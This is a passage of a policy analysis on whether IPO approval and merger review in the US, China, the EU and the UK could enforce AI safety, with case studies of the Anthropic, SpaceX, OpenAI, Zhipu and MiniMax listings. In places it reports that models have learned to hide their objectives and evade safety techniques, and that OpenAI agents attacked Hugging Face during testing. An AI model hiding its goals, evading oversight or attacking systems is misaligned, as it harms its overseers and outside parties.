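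Existing safety laws can affect this process in one way, through disclosure. SEC rules require a company to describe material legal proceedings, including any that it knows a government authority is contemplating. If OpenAI goes public while California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack is pending, it will almost certainly have to describe the suit in its prospectus. The SEC could hold up the offering if OpenAI left the suit out, but it would have no comparable ground to do so over careless model testing.

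### When states judged the merits

Unlike the SEC, securities regulators in many states once had the power of "merit review". They could refuse to let a company sell shares to residents if they considered the terms unfair or the investment too risky. In the best-known case, Massachusetts barred Apple's December 1980 IPO because it considered the shares too risky at their price. Apple went ahead in other states and raised about $100 million.

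The National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996 ended state merit review of shares listed on the main exchanges. States may still prosecute fraud in the sale of these shares, but they may not require the company to register with them, nor may they impose conditions based on the merits of the offering or the company. Under the Act, Massachusetts could not have made Anthropic's safety practices a condition of selling listed shares to the state's residents.

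The Apple story is a weaker argument against merit review when the aim is AI safety. People usually cite it because state officials kept residents from buying one of the best investments of the century. But a buyer who misjudges Apple loses their own money, whereas a dangerous model can hurt people who never bought a share, and informing investors gives those people no choice. Existing merit review wasn't designed to protect them either, since officials looked at matters such as the share price and how little insiders had paid. A safety version would need a new statute, different expertise and, for shares on a national exchange, a change in federal law.

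### Two cases in which listing changed conduct

The SEC has sometimes used its control over timing to change what a company does. In January 2012 the private equity firm Carlyle, which was preparing to go public, added a clause to its partnership agreement that would have forced investors to take disputes to private arbitration and give up class actions. SEC staff told Carlyle they did not expect to speed up its registration statement if the clause remained. Carlyle dropped it in early February and listed in May.

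No rule prohibited the arbitration clause, but the staff objected to it, and Carlyle dropped it within weeks because the listing mattered more to it. For more than a decade afterwards, other companies understood that such a clause would cause trouble.

On 17 September 2025, the commissioners voted three to one to reverse this position, adopting a policy statement that a mandatory arbitration clause would no longer affect whether the SEC sped up a filing. Since the earlier practice had never been a formal rule, they could end it without the public consultation that changing a rule requires. They could remove an informal safety condition imposed by SEC staff just as easily.

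The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities had refused to give it full access to audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. After an accounting fraud at Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law on 18 December 2020. The act required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three consecutive years. Congress later cut this period to two years.

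In December 2021 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board determined that it could not fully inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. Chinese regulators signed an access agreement on 26 August 2022, and the board's inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn. On 15 December 2022 the board announced that it had gained full access for the first time and withdrew its determination. Its inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they examined.

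The timing suggests that the threat of delisting worked, since years of negotiation had achieved much less. It was a much greater threat than a comment letter because Congress had written the requirement and the penalty into law, an expert body could check compliance, and well over a hundred companies already on American exchanges stood to lose their listings. Congress could do the same for AI by banning trading in a developer's shares unless independent evaluators had access to its models, but the SEC could not plausibly impose such a ban on its own authority.

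Both cases also concerned investor protection, so they were close to the SEC's ordinary work. Carlyle's clause limited investors' right to sue, and the closed audit files kept them from trusting a company's accounts.

### SpaceX and the requests for delay

SpaceX's offering was the first of the year to include a frontier developer. The company published its registration statement on 20 May, amended it on 3 June and listed on 12 June. The offering eventually totalled nearly $86 billion, including the underwriters' extra shares, according to *Anthropic files for its IPO* (Primack, 2026).

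Before the company published its filing, several AI safety groups wrote a letter aimed at its investors. WIRED reported that they argued xAI's poor safety record could complicate how investors viewed the combined company. The signatories included Encode, The Midas Project and Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit whose founders, Steven Adler and Page Hedley, had both worked at OpenAI. The groups were trying to make safety a financial question, which is sensible when the only test is whether information is material to investors.

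SpaceX disclosed some of xAI's problems. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access* describes SpaceX's warning to investors of possible lawsuits and government action over allegations that people had used the company's AI products to make sexual images without consent, including images of children. The law didn't require SpaceX to say what xAI would do to stop people from making such images.

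People who wrote to the SEC mostly raised other matters. The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include large public pension funds, read the amended filing and sent a letter on 9 June objecting to SpaceX's combination of governance and shareholder litigation terms (CII, 2026). The next day Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the SEC to delay the offering. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Calls on SEC to Delay SpaceX IPO* (2026), she wanted fuller disclosure of the valuation and of Musk's control, an investigation of whether index funds were protecting their investors, and the removal of a mandatory arbitration clause. The same type of clause had delayed Carlyle's offering in 2012, but SpaceX listed two days after Warren's letter.

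On 16 June the SOC Investment Group, which advises union pension funds, complained that SpaceX's IPO filing left out the departure of most of xAI's co-founders. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that the group also pointed to a post in which Musk said xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". The group argued that SpaceX should have considered whether xAI's assets had lost value. The SEC declined to comment.

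SOC's argument was about accounting, although an AI developer that loses most of its founders may well have become less safe. SOC also made the argument four days after the listing, when the SEC could no longer simply refuse to declare the registration statement effective.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic's IPO filing discussed risks at much greater length than SpaceX's or Meta's. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors took up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the length of the risk factors at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's IPO.

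Some of it is startling for a document meant to sell shares. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, draws out several more specific admissions:

- Anthropic's models write a growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its safety research, so a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) could undermine that research.
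- The models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".
- The insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The most useful disclosure came a week later, in the first amendment. Anthropic added that it might "imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Because this statement concerns a specific threshold and the near future, investors can ask whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, and an official enforcing California's SB 53 can compare the answer with the company's published safety documents.

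It's hard to tell how much of this the SEC prompted. Rijo reads the amendment as an update of the company's accounts, not a response to staff comments. The SEC publishes its comment letters no sooner than 20 business days after a statement takes effect, or about 17 December 2026 for Anthropic, so in early December outsiders could not know whether the staff had asked about safety.

Critics disagreed about what Anthropic's IPO filing was missing. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argued that a second kind of prospectus should cover the risks to people other than investors. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the existing text understated the danger even to investors. He said the company mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary. He also noted its claim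 that it will lose to rivals unless its models help to build their successors.

Mowshowitz's complaint is a stronger argument against using disclosure as a safety tool than Chakravorti's, which asks for something securities law was never meant to provide. Mowshowitz thinks a company wrote 93 pages of warnings and still left investors underestimating the risks.

The SEC also had no authority over Anthropic's internal safeguards. The prospectus describes a public benefit corporation in which the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of directors, while the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz reads the terms as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The attorneys general who reviewed OpenAI's structure could bargain over provisions like these, but the SEC only had to make sure Anthropic described them.

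The description also doesn't commit Anthropic to much. Experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said the terms gave the company wide leeway to decide whether it was benefiting society. The article notes that Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, where it had no legal force. A prospectus has to be true when investors buy the shares, but a company can later change a policy that it described honestly.

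New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, urged Anthropic to pause its plans for an initial public offering until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Levine had no power to stop the offering, which went ahead the following month.

### OpenAI's unfinished offering

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI announced on 8 June that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing. It disclosed the filing because it thought the news would get out anyway. It had not decided when to list and thought some of its plans would be easier as a private company. Primack reports that by late October OpenAI did not expect to list until 2027 and was said to be raising another $30 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

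On 12 May, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, and nine other state attorneys general asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings closely. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) reports that they were concerned about conflicts of interest between OpenAI's business and the personal investments of its chief executive, Sam Altman. They argued that state pension funds would probably become "forced buyers" because index funds would have to hold the shares. They asked for transparency about the alleged conflicts but did not ask for safety conditions.

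Aguilar and Bracy of EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition that had lobbied California over the restructuring, argued in July that the SEC should "pause or condition" the offering until OpenAI had fully disclosed the risks of its governance. They said the nonprofit's authority over safety decisions was undefined, and warned that a court or regulator could decide the nonprofit had received too little for its assets and order OpenAI to give it more shares.

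The coalition's request is probably the best form a safety request to the SEC can take, because it explains why a term that matters for safety, the nonprofit's power over risky decisions, could cost shareholders money. If the SEC agreed, it could require OpenAI to state which decisions need the safety committee's approval, but it could not require the committee to use its power.

The SEC is not publicly known to have delayed or imposed conditions on any of the three offerings in response to these requests. OpenAI put off its own listing, so the SEC has had little to delay there. SEC staff may have raised some of the same points in private comments.

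### Whether disclosure makes anyone safer

The best argument for disclosure is the size of the liability for getting it wrong. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, people who bought shares in an offering can sue over a material misstatement or omission in the registration statement without proving intent to mislead. The company has very few defences. Its directors and underwriters can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, so the 22 banks selling Anthropic's shares had a reason to ask its engineers difficult questions.

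Investors' claims can far exceed any fine in an AI safety statute. Suppose Anthropic had hidden a serious safety failure, and its discovery pushed the shares 10% below their $83 offering price. Buyers of all 1.127 billion shares could then claim about $9.4 billion in total, whereas the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Congress also excluded IPOs from the 1995 law that protects many corporate forecasts from lawsuits, so a company going public must be especially careful with its predictions.

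After listing, a company must file quarterly and annual reports, and its executives can face fraud claims if they knowingly mislead the market. These continuing duties partly answer the objection that approval happens only once.

Section 11 liability protects only shareholders, and only from losing money because they were misled. If a developer takes a dangerous risk that raises its share price, shareholders have no loss to claim. If a model injures thousands of people after the company gave a full and accurate warning, the victims cannot recover under section 11, and shareholders may not be able to either. Disclosing that it may lose the ability to measure its models' alignment helps protect Anthropic from this liability, and would protect it just as much if the problem then got worse.

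Risk factor sections grow long because a warning takes little effort to write and can defeat a later lawsuit, so lawyers include everything they can think of. An investor reading 93 pages of warnings may struggle to tell a remote possibility from an urgent problem. Courts have set some limits. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed a suit against Google's parent company, Alphabet, over its failure to update its risk warnings after it discovered a privacy flaw. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that warns its models might escape its control when it knows they already have.

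Jia proposes that the SEC use its comment letters to establish what counts as material for AI companies. This would need no new statute, and because the letters eventually become public, questions to one developer would guide others. Staff could ask, for instance, which capability thresholds a company expects to reach within a year and what it has committed to do at each. The proposal depends on SEC staff wanting to ask such questions and on commissioners backing them.

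Those commissioners are moving the other way. Under its chair, Paul Atkins, the SEC wants to make it easier for companies to go public and stay public, and Aguilar and Bracy write that it has proposed lighter disclosure for higher-valued offerings, which would include any frontier developer's. The 2025 reversal on arbitration also weakens enforcement by investors. Companies fear Section 11 mainly because thousands of investors can sue together, and a clause like the one Warren objected to at SpaceX would require each investor to bring a separate claim in private arbitration. The SEC could still sue over a false statement about safety, but fewer investors would have a practical way to do so.

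## Listing approval in China

A Chinese company that wants to list its shares abroad or in Hong Kong must file with the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC). The CSRC can hold up a listing over matters other than investor protection, including whether the company has registered its AI models with the internet regulator. This system dates from 2023, but the government had stopped one huge listing and undone another before then.

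### Ant Group and Didi

Ant Group, a payments and lending company affiliated with the online retailer Alibaba, was due to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. It planned to raise at least $34 billion, more than any previous IPO, and the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) had cleared the offering. On 24 October Ant's controlling shareholder, Jack Ma, criticized financial regulation in a speech. On 2 November four regulators, including the central bank and the CSRC, summoned Ma and two executives. Under draft rules published the same day, online lenders would have to fund at least 30 percent of the loans they issued jointly with banks. Ant had been funding about 2 percent of its loans. On 3 November the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, citing the meeting and the change in regulation, and the Hong Kong offering stopped too.

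In April 2021 the regulators told Ant to become a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision. Ma gave up control in January 2023, when his share of the votes fell from more than 50 percent to about 6 percent. That July the authorities fined Ant and its subsidiaries 7.12 billion yuan (about $985 million).

The regulators had a serious reason to act, since a lender that funds only 2 percent of its loans loses little when borrowers default. But Ant's prospectus had described this business model, and the regulators stepped in nine days after Ma's speech, so investors couldn't tell whether the business model or the speech had prompted them. Ant also needed the same regulators' permission to lend and process payments, so they might have forced the restructuring even if it had never tried to go public.

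Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, listed in New York on 30 June 2021 and raised $4.4 billion. Didi had not needed the CSRC's approval because its parent company was registered in the Cayman Islands. On 2 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, opened a data security review and barred Didi from registering new users. On 4 July the CAC ordered app stores to remove Didi's app.

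Didi announced in December 2021 that it would leave the New York exchange, and its shares stopped trading there in June 2022, after losing more than 80 percent of their value. About six weeks later the CAC fined the company 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) for breaking data laws, and fined its chairman and its president 1 million yuan each. Didi could not resume registering new users until January 2023.

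The government then began checking companies before they listed. From February 2022 the CAC required internet platforms holding data on more than a million users to pass a cybersecurity review before listing in a foreign country. The CSRC's broader rules followed a year later.

### How the filing works

The China Securities Regulatory Commission's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Overseas Securities Offering and Listing* took effect on 31 March 2023. In its explanatory notes, the CSRC complained that some companies had deliberately avoided regulation by listing overseas and had even endangered national security. It did not name the companies, but Didi is the obvious example.

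A company can no longer avoid the CSRC by registering in the Cayman Islands. The measures cover a foreign-registered company if Chinese businesses account for more than half of its revenue, profit, total assets or net assets, and if either it operates mainly in China or most of its senior managers are Chinese citizens or live there. Such a company names its main Chinese operating business to file on its behalf, while a company registered in China files for itself. The filing is due within three working days of the application to list abroad.

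The CSRC's guideline on documents for overseas offerings and listings (*监管规则适用指引——境外发行上市类第2号*) requires a prospectus and an opinion from a Chinese law firm. The company must also attach any applicable approvals from its sector's regulators and the results of any applicable security assessment by a central government department. If it thinks one of these doesn't apply, it must explain why in writing. The law firm must reach definite conclusions and may not use evasive phrases such as "basically complies".

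Officially this is a filing rather than a request for permission, though the difference is smaller than it sounds. China Daily reported in 2023 that the CSRC had stopped its earlier approval procedure. The CSRC has 20 working days to process a complete filing, but this period pauses while the company answers questions or the CSRC consults other ministries. Unlike the American rules, the measures do not clear a listing by default if the CSRC misses its deadline. Companies may discuss sector policy with the CSRC before they file. Under 中国证监会's *监管规则适用指引——境外发行上市类第4号*, a guideline on such contacts, they may not contact the CSRC after filing until it sends its first questions.

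Lawyers at the firm Han Kun tracked the filing system's first few months in 王, 张 and colleagues (2023), *境内企业境外上市备案情况更新（截至 2023 年 8 月 11 日）*. The CSRC usually sent its first questions after two or three weeks, and successful companies waited eight or nine weeks in total. By 11 August 2023 the CSRC had cleared 21 of at least 115 applicants. The system now handles a large market. The firm later counted 138 Chinese companies that listed abroad in 2025, 112 of them in Hong Kong (王, 张 and colleagues, 2026, *2025年终总结*).

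A company that lists without filing faces a fine of 1 million to 10 million yuan (about $140,000 to $1.4 million), which is trivial compared with the proceeds of a large IPO. Hong Kong's exchange provides a stronger sanction, because it expects to see the CSRC's clearance before it holds a listing hearing.

None of these rules mentions AI, but several could reach a developer of dangerous models:

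| Provision | Effect | Possible use for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Measures, article 8(2) | No listing if a central government department finds it may endanger national security | A ministry could object to a developer, but the danger must come from the listing |
| Measures, article 8(4) | No listing during a formal investigation of a suspected crime or major violation | An open case under an AI law could freeze a listing |
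| Measures, article 9 | Company must correct problems, make promises or sell assets if a department requires it for national security | Promises about how the company secures its models |
| Guideline No. 2 | Lawyers check whether the company kept promises from earlier filings | A second look at those promises when the company next sells shares |

Article 9 is the closest parallel to the bargaining over OpenAI's recapitalization because it lets officials demand promises that no other law requires. It also applies much more broadly than charity law, covering any Chinese company that lists abroad.

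### What the CSRC asks about AI

Since April 2023, the CSRC has published its follow-up questions roughly weekly. Most of the questions concern shares and ownership. *证监会国际司一周内对12家拟境外上市企业出具补充材料要求* (常, 2026) describes a week in June when the CSRC questioned 12 companies. The owner of a toothpaste brand had to answer questions on six subjects, including how it had priced shares for earlier investors and whether its product claims followed the rules.

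On 31 October 2025 the CSRC published questions for Beijing Junzheng, a chip designer that had applied to list in Hong Kong. Zhitong Finance's *Beijing Junzheng (300223.SZ) Proposes Hong Kong Stock Listing* (2025) reproduces them in translation. The CSRC asked Junzheng to explain its business model and its involvement with large models "in easy-to-understand language", and to state whether it had completed "the relevant big model filing". It also asked whether the company ran websites or apps or supplied content to others, how it kept that content secure, how much user data it held, and how it would protect the data before and after listing. Junzheng's lawyers had to verify the answers.

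The "big model filing" is a registration with the CAC. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register. The CSRC was therefore using its listing approval to check compliance with another regulator's rule. This is a clear example of a transaction approval being used to enforce an existing AI duty, which neither the OpenAI agreement nor the American listings provided.

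The CSRC asked other companies more general questions. It asked a robot maker for details of its large-model business, according to GMT8 Press' *Canop Robotics Plans to List on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange* (2025). It asked a tax software company whether its business involved large models and, if so, for what functions, according to GMT8 Press' *Qingtian's Full Tax Pass is planning a Hong Kong IPO* (2026). In April 2026 it asked XSKY, a data storage company, to explain its business involving large models. None of these companies is a frontier developer. The CSRC seems to ask because many kinds of businesses now involve large models and it wants to know which rules apply.

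It checks compliance with other ministries' policies in much the same way. Zhitong Finance's *Baiwei Storage (688525.SH) to be listed on Hong Kong stocks* (2025) reports questions about whether a memory maker's technology exports had complied with the rules. A battery chemicals company had to explain whether its projects counted as high in energy use and emissions, according to Zhitong Finance's *Shi Dashenghua (603026.SH) Proposes Hong Kong Stock IPO* (2026). Even for an AI company, the main concern may be financial. When SiliconFlow, which runs AI models for other businesses, applied to list in Hong Kong, the headline of 中金在线's *硅基流动拟港股IPO* (2026) singled out a question about the price new shareholders had paid.

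A published question is only modest evidence of enforcement. It gives a company a strong reason to complete a missing registration before replying, but it doesn't show that the CSRC would refuse a listing because the registration was missing.

### Zhipu and MiniMax

The filing has also covered two companies that train large models themselves. Zhipu grew out of computer science research at Tsinghua University, and MiniMax makes chatbots, video generators and the companion app Talkie. MiniMax submitted its prospectus confidentially in June 2025 (Zhang, 2025, *Chinese AI Firms MiniMax, Zhipu Clear Hong Kong IPO Hearings*). The CSRC cleared both companies on 12 December, according to Finet, and they passed their exchange hearings within a week. Zhipu raised about $560 million when it listed on 8 January 2026, and MiniMax raised about $620 million when it listed the next day.

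Finet lists both developers as confidential applicants. 王 and colleagues explain that such companies may ask the CSRC to postpone publishing details of their filings. This gives outsiders less chance to follow the review. Model registration was unlikely to be an obstacle for either developer, because both were in the first group of companies that the government allowed to offer chatbots to the public, in August 2023.

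Zhipu's and MiniMax's prospectuses summarize the Chinese rules that apply to their businesses, including those on generative AI, but the passages on the companies' own plans are more revealing. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* found that Zhipu expects large models to pass through five stages, ending in "consciousness", and that Zhipu warns investors it may not reach the last stages. MiniMax hopes everyone will eventually have an AI companion. It acknowledges some legal risk from misuse of companion apps, but ChinaTalk thought it was naive about the social risks.

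Zhipu also tries to stand out on safety. According to ChinaTalk, it was the only Chinese company among the AI developers that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024. The signatories promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. A listing authority could easily ask whether Zhipu had set its thresholds and what they were. None of the CSRC's published questions to Junzheng were about such risks.

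China's registration system was designed mainly to control what AI services tell the public. The national standard for its security assessments lists 31 risks under five headings: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations such as copying protected work, infringement of personal rights, and answers too unreliable for specialized uses such as medicine. A chatbot that can break into a company's servers could still do well on all five.

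The registration rules also exclude models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so a similar incident at a Chinese developer could happen before the developer had to register. A government-backed framework published in September 2025 discusses loss of control and the use of AI to make weapons, but it is voluntary. Until a binding rule covers these dangers, the CSRC has no completed filing or assessment to ask for.

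### What other countries could copy

China's power over listings comes largely from the fact that officials can withhold consent without defending their decision in court. Under China's Data Security Law, the decision in a data security review is final. Companies can sue over many other official decisions, but a company that needs the same ministries' goodwill for its next licence has little reason to try. Didi, for example, publicly accepted its fine. An American or European agency that froze a listing on such broad grounds would probably soon have to justify its decision to a judge.

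The government's discretion also makes listing approval unpredictable. It acted against Ant after the company had been cleared to list, and against Didi after its shares had begun trading. This is unfair to investors. It is also a poor way to make AI safer, because a developer that can't tell which practices will block its listing may put more effort into pleasing officials than into testing its models.

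Some companies will try to leave China to avoid listing approval. ChinaTalk raises the question of why MiniMax, which has two large subsidiaries in Singapore, didn't move abroad altogether, as the AI company Manus had done. (Manus later came under China's separate review of foreign takeovers.) The CSRC makes leaving harder by looking at where a company actually operates, not just at its address, but a young company with few assets can still move its staff.

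The CSRC also wants AI companies to list. In June 2026 its chairman, Wu Qing, promised to "actively support" good large-model companies in going public, according to Global Times' *China's top securities regulator to expand support for IPOs in AI field* (2026). He also opened a Shanghai listing standard for firms that are not yet profitable to AI companies. This goal gives the CSRC a reason to keep its safety questions easy to answer.

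Two of the Chinese rules could work in a country with stronger courts. A legislature could require a frontier developer to attach a certificate from an AI safety regulator to its listing documents, much as Chinese companies attach approvals from their sector's regulators. Securities officials would only have to check that the certificate was there, not judge the model. A developer denied a certificate could challenge the safety regulator's reasons in court.

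The other is the bar on listing during a formal investigation. Unlike the SEC's power to refuse an earlier date, it is not limited to investigations under securities law. Under a rule like article 8(4), OpenAI might have been unable to list until California finished investigating the Hugging Face attack, which would have given it a strong reason to cooperate. But the rule would also let an official delay a trillion-dollar company's listing by opening a case, before proving anything. A legislature that copied the rule would need to limit which investigations count and how long they can block a listing.

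## Merger review under competition law

Developers also grow by buying other companies, and competition authorities review the largest purchases. Unlike the SEC, these authorities regularly attach conditions to deals, and they can try to block a deal that conditions would not fix. But the law gives them these powers to protect competition, so they would have to justify any safety condition as a way to keep companies competing.

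### How a US review works

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before they complete a large acquisition. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Trade Commission Announces 2026 HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees* lists the current thresholds. A purchase that leaves the buyer holding $133.9 million or less requires no notice, while one that leaves it holding more than $535.5 million requires notice unless an exemption applies. Between these thresholds, whether notice is required depends on the size of the two companies. Buying a leading frontier developer outright would far exceed the upper threshold.

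The companies must then wait, usually for 30 days, while one of the agencies does an initial review. Most reviews end there. If the agency has concerns, it can issue a "second request", which Illinois Lawyer Now's *New Federal Premerger Filing Thresholds Set* (2026) describes as a formal request for extensive data. The companies can't close the deal until they have complied and, in most cases, another 30 days have passed. Gathering the documents often takes months.

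A second request can cover internal emails and product plans, so an agency could learn a lot about how a developer tests its models. But the Act keeps this material confidential, so the agency could do little with it. For example, the FTC could not simply pass it to California's attorney general to help enforce SB 53.

At the end of the review, the agency can let the deal close, negotiate a settlement or ask a federal judge to block it. If the agency does nothing, the companies may complete the deal. Companies that do so too early face a fine for each day of the violation. The daily fine was $53,088 before the 2026 adjustment, according to Bracewell's *FTC Announces HSR Notification Threshold and Filing Fee Increases for 2026*.

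### What an authority must show

Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition" or to tend to create a monopoly. An agency that challenges a deal has to identify a market and explain how the deal would weaken competition in it, for example by raising prices, worsening products or slowing innovation.

A safety risk alone doesn't meet this test. If a careless developer buys a robotics company and plans to put its own models in charge of heavy machinery, the purchase might well endanger people. But section 7 gives the agency no grounds to object if the companies don't compete and the deal wouldn't help the buyer shut out its rivals.

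Safety benefits cannot excuse a merger that harms competition. In 1963 the US Supreme Court blocked a merger of two Philadelphia banks and held that wider social or economic benefits could not justify an anticompetitive deal. Two leading AI developers would therefore struggle to defend a merger by arguing that the combined company would face less pressure to rush out its models.

The European Union and the United Kingdom use similar competition tests, but they leave more room for other concerns:

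| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | May substantially lessen competition | Would significantly impede effective competition | Substantial lessening of competition |
| Notice | Compulsory above size thresholds | Compulsory above turnover thresholds | Voluntary, but the authority can investigate |
| Who can block a deal | A court, at an agency's request | European Commission, subject to appeal | Competition and Markets Authority, subject to appeal |
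| Other grounds in merger law | None | Member states may protect public security, media plurality and sound finance | Ministers may protect media plurality, financial stability and the response to public health emergencies |

The EU's merger regulation also lets a member state ask the European Commission to recognize another public interest. A government could put forward AI safety, but it would have to convince the Commission that its proposed measure was proportionate and compatible with EU law. When the Commission began revising its merger guidelines in 2025, it asked how merger review should treat security and other public policy aims. New guidelines can change how officials apply the legal test for mergers, but they cannot change the test.

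The UK has the clearest way to add a safety ground. A minister can intervene in a merger on a new public interest ground and ask Parliament to approve the ground afterwards. In September 2008 the government did this for financial stability, so that Lloyds TSB could rescue the bank HBOS. Parliament approved the ground in October, and the minister cleared the merger despite the competition authority's concerns. Ministers added a public health ground in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. They could add AI safety in the same way and then attach safety conditions to a merger that posed no threat to competition. The merger would still have to qualify for review, which has been the main obstacle in AI cases.

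### Safety as a form of quality

Safety could matter under the ordinary test only as part of a product's quality. Companies compete on quality as well as price, and authorities can object to a merger that would make products worse. Safety testing counts as part of quality if customers value it.

The European Commission has used similar reasoning about privacy. When it reviewed Microsoft's purchase of the professional network LinkedIn in 2016, it worried that Microsoft would use Windows and Office to push aside LinkedIn's competitors, including the German network XING, which offered users stronger privacy protection. The Commission treated privacy as something the networks competed on. It cleared the deal after Microsoft made promises that would keep the market open to rivals, but it did not require Microsoft to promise better privacy.

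Suppose a developer that tests each model for two weeks before release buys another developer that tests for eight weeks and lets outside experts take part. After the merger, the buyer applies its two-week schedule to every model. To block the deal, an authority would have to prove several things.

The competition authority would first have to show that customers care about safety testing. Banks and hospitals might have chosen the stricter developer because of its testing, and surveys, contracts and sales records could confirm this. If most customers preferred to get new models six weeks sooner, the companies could argue that the merger improved the product.

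The authority would then have to show that the two companies put pressure on each other over safety. This is difficult, because customers who left the target over weaker testing would be unlikely to switch to the laxer buyer. Competition from the buyer therefore probably did not keep the target's standards high. A better argument is that the target put pressure on the buyer, which was losing cautious customers and would have had to improve its testing to win them back. Internal documents might show that the buyer had planned longer tests and dropped the plan once it agreed to the merger.

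Finally, the authority would have to show that none of the remaining developers would test just as strictly, because customers could switch to one that did.

Even a successful case would protect only what customers value. Someone who uses a model to attack a power grid harms people who may never have bought anything from the developer, and customers have little reason to pay for those people's safety. An authority that relied on the quality argument would also be defending competition, which may increase this danger by pushing developers to release models sooner.

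### How authorities treated AI partnerships

The largest technology companies have mostly invested in frontier developers rather than buying them. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined several of these partnerships and imposed no conditions on any of them. UK law lets it review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's policy, a much lower level of influence than outright control. The target must also have enough UK turnover, or the two companies must have a large enough share of a UK market.

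| Partnership | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | Reviewed and cleared, September 2024 | Hiring most of Inflection's staff and licensing its technology counted as a merger, but Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Could not review, September 2024 | Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' combined market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | Could not review, November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
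| Microsoft and OpenAI | Could not review, March 2025 | Microsoft had held material influence since 2019 and had not moved up to control |

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back four days later. Microsoft may have had an important role in his return, so the CMA looked into whether Microsoft now controlled OpenAI. The CMA concluded in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" but did not control OpenAI's commercial policy.

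Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence over OpenAI since its first investment in 2019. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided not to investigate then because OpenAI sold nothing in the UK, and by 2023 the deadline for reviewing the 2019 deal had passed. UK law generally gives the CMA only four months after a deal closes or becomes public. An investor can therefore gain influence over a small laboratory, and the deadline for review can pass, long before anyone knows how important the laboratory will become.

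In January 2025, while the CMA was reviewing the partnership, Microsoft gave up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power. The CMA gave particular weight to OpenAI's reduced dependence on Microsoft. According to the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), the authority invited comments in December 2023, formally launched its inquiry on 4 March 2025 and announced the result the next day.

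If the CMA had been able to proceed, it would have examined whether Microsoft might restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models, among other competition concerns. The CMA was interested in Altman's dismissal as evidence of who controlled OpenAI. Its remit did not cover whether the nonprofit's board could still restrain the company on safety.

EU merger law applies only when a company acquires lasting control of another, and the European Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired such control of OpenAI. In the United States, the FTC used its power to demand information for a general study. Its staff report of January 2025 covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the investors had gained rights to be consulted and to receive a share of revenue, and that the developers had to spend much of the money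 on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers and could expose sensitive information. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law or impose conditions.

Microsoft hired Inflection's staff and licensed its technology without buying the company, which is a common way to avoid merger review. The UK decision shows that an authority can sometimes treat such an arrangement as a merger anyway.

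### A merger condition about political advertising

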